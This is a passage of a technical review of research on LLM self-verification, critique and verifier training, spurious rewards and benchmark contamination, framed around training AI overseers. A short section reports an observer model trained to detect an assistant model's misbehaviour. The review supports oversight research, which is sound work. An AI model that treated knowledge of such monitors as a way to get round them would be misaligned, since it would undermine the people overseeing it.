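| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
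|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random, unchecked | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Those with the most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Those with the right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Those with the right answer and sound reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| As above, plus training to prefer sound reasoning | 80.5 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 91.2 |

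A solution can contain a mistake such as 9 × 5 = 50 and still end with the right answer. To catch such mistakes, Zhang's program recalculated the arithmetic with an algebra library, looked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and applied simple rules, such as that a count can't be negative. In the first round, it rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right final answer.

The last three rules in the table use an answer key, and the last two also use the algebra library, so their results don't show that a model can keep improving on its own verdicts. If retraining were perfect, every solution would pass these fixed checks after one round. Retraining here was imperfect, so the share that passed rose gradually over several rounds.

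The answer key alone raised the score by less than a point over the majority vote, probably because the most common answer from a model that starts at 80.5% is usually right. Zhang attributes the larger gain from checking the reasoning to the removal of flawed steps. That is plausible, but the study didn't test discarding a third of the right-answer solutions at random, so it can't rule out that training on fewer solutions had an effect.

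Solutions became less varied under every rule. Zhang measured how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the first and fifth rounds, overlap rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without checking, from 0.31 to 0.41 with the answer key, and from 0.30 to 0.35 with the reasoning checks. Solutions can therefore become more alike even when the filter accepts no wrong answers. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result with ground-truth labels, because a model can still be able to reach a solution after it has fewer ways of writing it.

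### A model of the training dynamics

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of the loop with two equations. They measure performance by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, so lower is better. *U*<sub>s</sub> is the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer (the solver), and *U*<sub>v</sub> is that of the answer the model selects from several samples (the verifier). Their difference is the gap, *G* = *U*<sub>s</sub> − *U*<sub>v</sub>. The equations are

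$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

where *t* is training time, *E* is a driving force that grows with the gap, and α, β, *k* and *b* are constants to fit to the data. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is greater than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for *G* alone, with the solution

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

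where *G*<sub>0</sub> is the initial gap. The gap shrinks exponentially, and the solver's total improvement is α/(α − β) times the amount by which it shrinks. Suppose *b* is zero. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver gains exactly the initial gap, as in the ideal case above. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice the initial gap. A verifier that learns along with the generator can therefore extend the improvement, but the improvement still ends.

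Sun and colleagues first assume that *E* is zero only when the gap is zero, which implies that the gap would close completely. They then approximate *E* by a straight line, which leads them to conclude that the gap may settle at *b*/*k* instead.

The exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini well (*R*² above 0.9), as accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. But the fit is weak evidence that the gap causes the improvement. Uncertainty measures how confident a model is, and a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. The selection step also favours answers with low uncertainty, so *U*<sub>v</sub> would tend to be lower than *U*<sub>s</sub> even if the model's verdicts were worthless.

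The predicted endpoint depends on how the verifier changes. Feng and colleagues propose similar equations, but in theirs the verification signal keeps getting stronger as long as the best generator has any ability. In the limit, those equations predict perfect accuracy for every model. In the paper's experiments, however, the gains levelled off within five passes through the data.

### What keeps a gap open

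In the ideal case, the gap closes because the verifier gives the same verdicts whenever it checks the same answers. New information can reopen it, as the answer key did for the knights and knaves puzzles. Another model can also supply new information, but only if it has information the first model lacks. Sun and colleagues replaced some of Llama-3.2-3B's self-selected answers with answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was 60% accurate, this raised Llama's final accuracy from 49.2% to 52.5%. On GSM8K, self-training had already brought Llama to 89%, close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%, and the outside answers lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.8 points.

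Models of similar strength can also help one another. Feng and colleagues trained three small models together. The models answered each question in turn, and the last one, which had seen the others' answers, provided the reference for training. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks. Even with this outside help, the gap between each generator and its best available verifier narrowed by 26–40% as generation improved.

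A model can continue training on its own checked answers without any labels if it has new problems to solve. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), models from Google's Gemma 4 family wrote their own problems from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". They kept problems whose answers they could reproduce in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question, but dropped those they already solved every time. A copy of the model that could see the proposed answer then guided the training of one that couldn't. The smaller Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.7% to 80.9%.

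On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same model gained 10.2 points when it answered immediately but only 1.2 when it could reason first. Even after training, its immediate answers were much less accurate (47.7%) than the original model's reasoned ones (69.9%). Much of the gain may therefore have come from bringing out ability the model already had. Sick and colleagues likewise say that the method can only amplify existing knowledge and that errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data.

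More checking can also widen a gap. If a verifier detects a particular flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent checks will almost certainly catch it, but no number of checks will catch a flaw it never detects. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. Qi and colleagues found that extra verdicts usually improved training for less compute than extra answers did. They also had the model revise answers it had rejected, then trained it on the revisions it accepted. This brought Gemma 3 12B to 52.8%, nearly the 53.6% it reached with one round of answer-key training. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision, partly because it often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

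### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to keep the gap open, combining outside labels, more checking and separate training for the verifier. The goal was a model that could write rigorous proofs in ordinary language. There was almost no gap at the start, because models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

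They therefore trained a verifier first. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The verifier had to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score, earning more reward for closer predictions. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. To prevent this, they trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted proof scores.

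Next, they trained a generator with the verifier's scores as its reward. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and it earned reward for admitting real errors. As it improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and a single pass of the verifier might miss them. So the researchers ran many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof got a low score if enough analyses found a confirmed flaw, and a score of 1 if none did. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. They then used these labels to train a better verifier for the next round.

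By the last two rounds, the automatic labels had replaced human ones entirely. Many slow checks can teach the verifier to catch flaws in one pass that it used to miss. The score of 1 is the weak point, because a proof with a flaw the verifier never notices would enter the training data as correct, just as in the simpler loops.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote and refined many proofs for each problem and checked each proof up to 64 times.

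Generation improved because the method aimed to improve it and passed skills in both directions between the generator and the verifier. Each round's generator started from the trained verifier's weights, and each later verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The published results describe the final generator, so they can't show how much the verifier training contributed to its proof-writing. They also don't include the size of the gap after each round, which would show whether the method maintained it.

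### What a narrower gap means for capability

A developer can't use this loop to narrow the gap while leaving the model's general capability unchanged. The loop narrows the gap either by improving generation, which raises the capability in the model's weights, or by making answers less varied, which can stop the model from finding solutions that it used to find occasionally.

The fourth step, retraining on the answers themselves, changes the model's generation. The first three steps only collect answers and verdicts, and a developer could use those to train a model to judge answers instead of writing them.

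## Training a model only to verify, and what happens to its answers

In several studies, models trained only to judge answers also got better at solving problems, even though they were never rewarded for solving them. The reported gains range from almost nothing to 19 points. The largest gain came from a model that learned from a stronger model's critiques and had probably already seen some of the test problems.

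### Rewarding nothing but correct verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three assistant models in two ways. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The problems came from DAPO, the mathematics set on which majority-vote training had collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' study. One copy of each model practised solving the problems. The other only judged its own solutions, in a loop with four steps:

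1. The current model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program labels each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. The program discards malformed or very long answers, along with problems the model never solved. From the rest it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
4. The model reads a question and one of these answers, and writes a verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.

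The equal split in the third step stops the model from earning rewards by always giving the more common verdict. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of *G* outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

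The table shows the results in percent. Solving accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks. Verdict accuracy is measured on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Solving, after generation training | Solving, after verification training | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, after generation training | Verdicts, after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
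| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Verification training improved the three models' verdicts by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, while generation training changed them by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4. The researchers conclude that learning to verify helps generation but that learning to generate doesn't help verification. The second conclusion holds for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters, generation training improved verdicts almost as much as verification training did.

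Other work, including Lu and colleagues' comparison of models before and after reasoning training, suggests that checking doesn't improve steadily as a model learns to solve problems. *Guided Verifier* (2026) took a model that reasons about images and text and used it as its own verifier at five stages of its RL training. The model's usefulness as a verifier did not rise in step with its reasoning, and a separately trained verifier worked better at every stage.

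Verification training may also improve a model's answers outside mathematics. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), researchers used RL to train a vision-language model to say which of two responses was better. They trained it on about 40,000 labelled pairs and removed the written scoring criteria so that the model had to work out its own reasons. After training, the model also answered questions better on a wide range of tasks.

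### The gain over the untrained model

*Learning to Self-Verify* describes verification training as comparable to generation training, but its main table has no row for the untrained models. Without that baseline, the table doesn't show whether both kinds of training helped, made little difference, or did harm.

The paper does give untrained scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in a separate test, where the model answered each problem 32 times and submitted its most common answer:

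| Benchmark | Untrained | After generation training | After verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Average | 23.1 | 23.4 | 25.1 |

Verification training added about 2 points on average, and generation training added 0.3, so matching generation training required little improvement from this model. The 3-point gain on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, amounts to 15 more problems solved. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

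A majority vote already removes much of the variation in an untrained model's answers, so the gain for single answers could be larger than 2 points. The paper's tables have no equivalent comparison with the untrained model for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. Their results show that the two kinds of training led to about the same scores, but not how much either changed them.

The same problem affects the paper's finding about answer length. After verification training, the largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per answer, compared with 4,458 after generation training. The researchers think the verification-trained model learned when checking was worthwhile and stopped checking needlessly. But without the untrained model's average, the difference could equally mean that generation training made answers longer.

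Chen, Wang and colleagues also alternated between the two kinds of training, which gave average solving accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, from the smallest model to the largest. All three scores beat generation training alone, so models seem to learn something from verification that they don't learn from practice at solving. At 3 billion parameters, however, verification training alone did just as well (29.5%).

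### Learning to write critiques

A critique gives a model more to imitate than a verdict does. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o write critiques of 50,000 solutions to questions from educational websites. About two-thirds of the questions were mathematical, and GPT-4o judged 56% of the solutions correct. They then fine-tuned three base models to write the critique from the question and solution. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on solutions that GPT-4o had approved, or on GPT-4o's own solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

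| Model | Untrained | Trained on approved solutions | Trained on GPT-4o's solutions | Trained on GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

All three models gained more from critique training than from imitating solutions, even though critique training gave them no practice in writing full solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved beyond mathematics, from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

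However, the critiques could suggest improvements as well as judge answers, so the models were also learning to write pieces of solutions in the words of a much stronger model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 57.1% with that model's critiques and 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also used MATH-500 to choose which version of each model to report, which may have inflated the scores on MATH.

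Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, went further and used a single problem. They collected varied solutions to it, had stronger models critique them, and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the critiques. The models improved on a range of reasoning tasks. One problem can't contain much mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out ability the models already had.

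In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained each model on its own critiques instead of a teacher's. Each model answered mathematics problems and critiqued its answers. The researchers kept only the critiques whose verdicts agreed with the answer key, and fine-tuned the model on those. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of its own correct solutions. This table shows accuracy averaged over two AIME contests, MATH-500 and GPQA.

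| Model | Untrained | Trained on its own solutions | Trained on its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The two small models barely improved, gaining half a point or less. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points, mostly on the AIME contests, and the largest gained 1.7. These models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning that include checks, so they may have had less to learn than the base models in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. The lack of a teacher may also explain the smaller gains, and neither paper includes an experiment that separates the two explanations.

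### Learning a fixed verdict

Much less seems to transfer when a model learns to verify without writing reasoning. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to reply to a question and solution with one of two fixed sentences, saying either that every step is correct or that there might be mistakes. Only the reply counted in training, so the models did not learn to reproduce the solution.

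The aim was to shorten answers, because reasoning models often recheck steps that are already right. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average answer on MATH-500 shrank from 3,790 tokens to 2,125, while accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, answers shrank from 14,321 tokens to 10,287 and accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8%, which is less than one extra problem. *Learning to Self-Verify* says the method sometimes lowers accuracy slightly.

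The researchers then varied the labels. When they swapped the two sentences, so that the model called right solutions wrong and wrong ones right, its answers got shorter by just as much. Answers also got shorter when the replies were the meaningless words "North" and "South", but not when the replies were random. The model must therefore have learned something from the difference between right and wrong solutions, and not just a habit of answering briefly.

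A further test showed that the trained model saved tokens by stopping less often to recheck correct work. Given the openings of 50 correct solutions, each cut off where the model had first written "Wait", the trained model was much less likely than the original to write that word next. When the researchers inserted an error such as 3 × 7 = 27, the probability was about 1% higher than in the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning made "Wait" less likely with or without the error.

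### How judging could teach solving

One explanation is that the model learns to solve problems in order to check them. Suppose it solves a problem correctly with probability *s* and accepts a proposed answer only if it matches its own. It then accepts right answers with probability *s*. When its own answer is wrong, it matches a given wrong answer with probability *m*. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdict accuracy is

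$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,1 + s - m(1-s)\,\big]$$

With *s* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.3, verdict accuracy is 61%. If *m* stays the same, each extra point of solving accuracy adds at least half a point of verdict accuracy, so rewarding correct verdicts also indirectly rewards solving. Zhou and colleagues give examples of verifiers that reject a right answer because they got a different one, which suggests that models do check answers by solving the problem themselves.

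The format of the training data may encourage the model to solve each problem in order to verify the answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, the formulas pair each question with the model's answer and leave out the reasoning trace, although the text also calls this answer a "solution". A model given only a final number has few ways to check it other than solving the problem.

Another possibility is that the model gets better at catching its own errors partway through an answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,545 problems. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, then asked each model to continue from there. The verification-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, while generation training helped only marginally. *VeriThinker*'s test with the word "Wait" also supports this explanation,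 but accuracy changed very little in that test, which suggests that this skill alone doesn't help the model solve many more problems.

During verification training, the model also sees solutions and learns which are correct. If a problem has a single numerical answer, labeling a solution "correct" reveals that answer. *Learning to Self-Verify* uses the same answer key to compute rewards for generation and verification training, so verification training doesn't withhold much information about the training problems. Who wrote the solutions matters less. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 55.1% when trained on critiques of its own solutions and 57.1% when trained on critiques of solutions by people and other models.

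Finally, a model that imitates a teacher's critiques can learn mathematics from the teacher. This explains why a better teacher gave better results, and why imitating GPT-4o's solutions also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 12.6 points. It can't explain the gains from self-written critiques or from rewards for correct verdicts, because those studies used no text written by a stronger model.

The studies differ in which of these explanations they leave open:

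| What the model learned to produce | Must it write out reasoning? | Stronger teacher? | Reported gain in solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques | Yes | Yes | 7.2 to 19.3 points |
| Its own critiques | Yes | No | 0.1 to 3.2 points |
| Verdicts, with a reward for correct ones | It can before the verdict | No | About 2 points at 1.5 billion parameters |
| One of two fixed sentences | No | No | 0.8 and 2.1 points on two benchmarks |

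The models and benchmarks also differ, so we can't use the table to rank the explanations. But it does suggest that the teacher accounts for a large part of the biggest gains. A developer who wants to limit transfer can change the output format, the teacher, or both. Later sections discuss these training design choices.

### Random rewards

Some models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards in RL training are unrelated to whether their answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

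Many of the best results for verification training come from the same models and benchmarks as the random-reward results. *Critique Fine-Tuning* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH by 24.8 points, only slightly more than random rewards did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training methods and measured the untrained model separately, but it shows that a large gain on this benchmark need not come from learning to critique.

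Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in reward signals. They report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations (leaked test problems, a bias in GRPO and the model's prior ability) and consider the question open.

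#### Leaked test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
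| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis and looks for the changes inside the network that switch it from reasoning to retrieval.

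Wu and colleagues tested the idea on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which could not have been in any model's training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these problems. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from learning to handle the prompt format. Base Qwen models do much worse when the question is wrapped in a chat template, a layout meant for assistant models, and training teaches them to handle it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model with better reasoning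 should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt and a few examples, which requires no training.

#### A bias in GRPO

In *Spurious Rewards*, the proposed cause is clipping. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If *ρ* is the new probability divided by the old one, clipping restricts the useful range to

$$1 - \varepsilon \le \rho \le 1 + \varepsilon$$

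where ε is often 0.2. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average inside this range. Above the range, the average push is down, and below it, the average push is up.

For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes at the two ends balance. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the average push is never down and the token tends to become more likely. Over many updates, this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. According to *Spurious Rewards*, that includes useful habits from pretraining, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of code. Wu and colleagues accept the bias but think it strengthens memorised answers.

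In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In repeated runs, the model often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes got worse with it on.

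#### Prior ability

*Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the gains from random rewards to the model's existing ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. Training without clipping then became unstable, and its accuracy dropped. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less than the larger model in its family. Contamination can't fully explain the gains if it predicts that the wrong model will improve more, although the paper notes that the Llama model's base and teacher also showed contamination on MATH-500.

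The paper's explanation starts from a group of *G* answers, of which *n* are right. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. Random rewards give them less, and the expected loss is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so it is smaller for a strong model. But this loss equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards give right answers no advantage on average. The formula helps explain why random rewards harm strong models less and why those models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

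#### What random rewards can reach

The most recent work studies the model rather than the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo-2 7B saved throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so leaked test problems could not explain the results.

An early version of the model barely improved even with correct rewards. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a baseline of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Developers then continue training on a smaller, higher-quality selection of text, which is called mid-training. Shortly into that stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a baseline of 13.5%.

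That average comes from eight runs whose results depended a lot on luck. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did far worse. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

In another experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The same number of correct answers were rewarded by chance in both cases, so prior accuracy, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses the term, can't explain the difference in their gains.

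The results also depended on the prompt. One version from mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the question with random tokens. Without that instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that these models had mathematical ability they weren't yet using, and that training could bring it out without information about which answers were right. They leave open whether the models reasoned better or just settled on a more reliable way of writing answers.

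### Which gains would count as a rise in capability

These explanations have different consequences for someone training an overseer. If a model retrieves leaked answers more often, its benchmark score rises but it is no better at new problems. If it learns to handle a chat template, it becomes more convenient to use, but changing the prompt would have produced the same ability. The overseer training hasn't made the model much more capable in either case.

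A model that goes from solving 13.5% of new problems to solving over 60% has become a better generator, even if training only brought out unused ability. Evidence that random rewards would have produced the same gain shows that learning to verify wasn't necessary for it, but the training still changed the weights in a way that improved generation.

What a developer can do about a gain in problem-solving depends on its source. If the model learns to solve problems directly from verdicts and critiques, a different kind of verification data might avoid the gain. If almost any training on mathematics prompts brings out the same ability, changing the verdicts won't help, and the developer would have to look at the prompts or the starting model.

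### Which transfer results survive

The test for leaked problems weakens some of the evidence in *Learning to Self-Verify*. Of its six benchmarks, Minerva and AIME 2025 showed little sign of leakage in Qwen2.5-7B, and on these two, verification training looks less impressive next to generation training:

| Model size | Minerva, after generation training | Minerva, after verification training | AIME 2025, after generation training | AIME 2025, after verification training |
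|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 12.4 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 billion | 17.0 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 7 billion | 25.3 | 25.2 | 18.1 | 11.7 |

The largest model led 74.7% to 70.9% on MATH-500, but a closely related model could reproduce part of that benchmark from memory. Compared with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, majority-vote accuracy rose 1.9 points on Minerva (about five problems) and did not change on AIME 2025.

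Two things count in the study's favour. It started from assistant models that could already use the chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that random rewards barely helped the assistant version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The improvement at continuing from faulty reasoning is also hard to explain by memorisation alone, although the test mixed problems from different benchmarks and some may have leaked. However, the study did not put a copy of the model through the same verification training with random rewards, so the gain of about 2 points could come from RL on mathematics prompts in general.

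*Critique Fine-Tuning* reports a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only part of which seems to come from learning to critique. On Minerva, where leakage was low, critique training raised accuracy from 13.6% to 42.3%, too large a rise to be explained by memorised problems. Training the same model to imitate GPT-4o's solutions raised accuracy to 25.7%, so the teacher and the answer format probably account for some of the gain. On GSM8K, where the untrained model already scored 91.6%, critique training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

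DeepSeek-Math-7B's gain of 7.2 points is more convincing evidence that critique training improves generation, because the model comes from outside the Qwen family and improved on all six benchmarks. It also gained more from training on critiques than from training on GPT-4o's solutions. But it learned from a much stronger model, so we can infer little from this about an overseer that learns only from labels.

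*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* has the best control for testing whether critique training itself improves a model's answers. Training on self-written critiques beat training on the same number of self-written solutions by 2.6 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.2 at 14 billion. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion model scored 39.4% before training, 40.2% after training on its own solutions, and 45.4% after training on critiques. Leaked problems and extra training in general are unlikely to explain the 5.2-point difference between the two methods. But the contest has only 30 problems, so that difference is about one and a half problems, and similar training did almost nothing for the two smaller models.

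*VeriThinker* provides the clearest evidence that verification labels themselves change how a model generates, because random labels did not have the same effect. The verification labels mainly changed the length of answers. Accuracy rose by 0.8 and 2.1 points, which is too small a gain to show that the model became better at solving problems, but gives no reason to think it became worse.

The evidence therefore indicates that training on written critiques modestly improves a model's own answers in mathematics, for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training that rewards only verdicts probably also improves answers slightly, but studies have not yet separated this gain from the effects of RL in general. In much larger overseers, the effect could be smaller if they have less unused ability to bring out, or larger if they rely more on solving a problem to judge it.

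## Choosing a training design that limits the gain in generation

A developer training an overseer wants it to get better at checking answers without getting better at producing them. Most researchers who train verifiers welcome gains in both. The design choices that matter are which weights are trained, what the verifier outputs, what it learns from, how large it is and what it checks. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from work with other aims.

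### Separate weights, an adapter or one shared model

The surest way to stop verifier training from changing a generator is to keep the training out of the generator's weights. Cobbe and colleagues used two full networks. An adapter does the same job with less memory. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it was and adds a small trainable correction, so that an input *x* produces

$$y = Wx + sB(Ax)$$

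where *s* is a fixed scale, *A* has only *r* rows and *B* only *r* columns. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and *r* is 32, the correction has about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as *W*. Setting *s* to zero restores the original model exactly.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a safety checker of this kind, which runs while the model writes. The generator and the checker share the lower layers, which run only once. In the upper layers, the generator uses its original weights and the checker uses adapted ones. The checker ends in a classification head, a small output layer that returns scores instead of words. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) uses a similar verifier, whose trainable parameters are equal in number to about 1% of the frozen network's.

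Neither design can change the generator's own answers. But neutrality in the weights concerns the network with its adapter switched on. If the adapter happened to make the layers it modifies better at solving problems, someone could use that gain by reconnecting the original output layer. A developer can check for this beforehand by reconnecting that layer and testing how well the network solves problems.

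Separating the observer from the assistant can also reduce accuracy. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the two are one model with one adapter, so the observer can use whatever the assistant computed. The researchers also trained two larger models from other families on the same data about the assistant. These scored 0.684 and 0.647 at detecting misbehaviour, compared with 0.907 for the observer that shared the assistant's weights. Differences between the base models may explain part of this large gap.

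Because the observer and the assistant shared weights, training the observer also affected the assistant somewhat, despite extra training that pulled the assistant back towards its original outputs. Asking the assistant about its own conduct scored 0.776 before the training and 0.892 afterwards. One of the researchers' explanations is that skill at self-report passed from the observer role to the assistant role. That transfer is welcome here, but if the observer had been learning to check mathematics, skill at mathematics might have passed to the assistant in the same way.

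### A number or written reasoning

A scoring head turns the network's final internal state into a score, and training adjusts the network only to make that score more accurate, so the verifier isn't trained to write out solutions. It also scores each solution in a single pass, which leaves little computation for solving a long problem and comparing the results.

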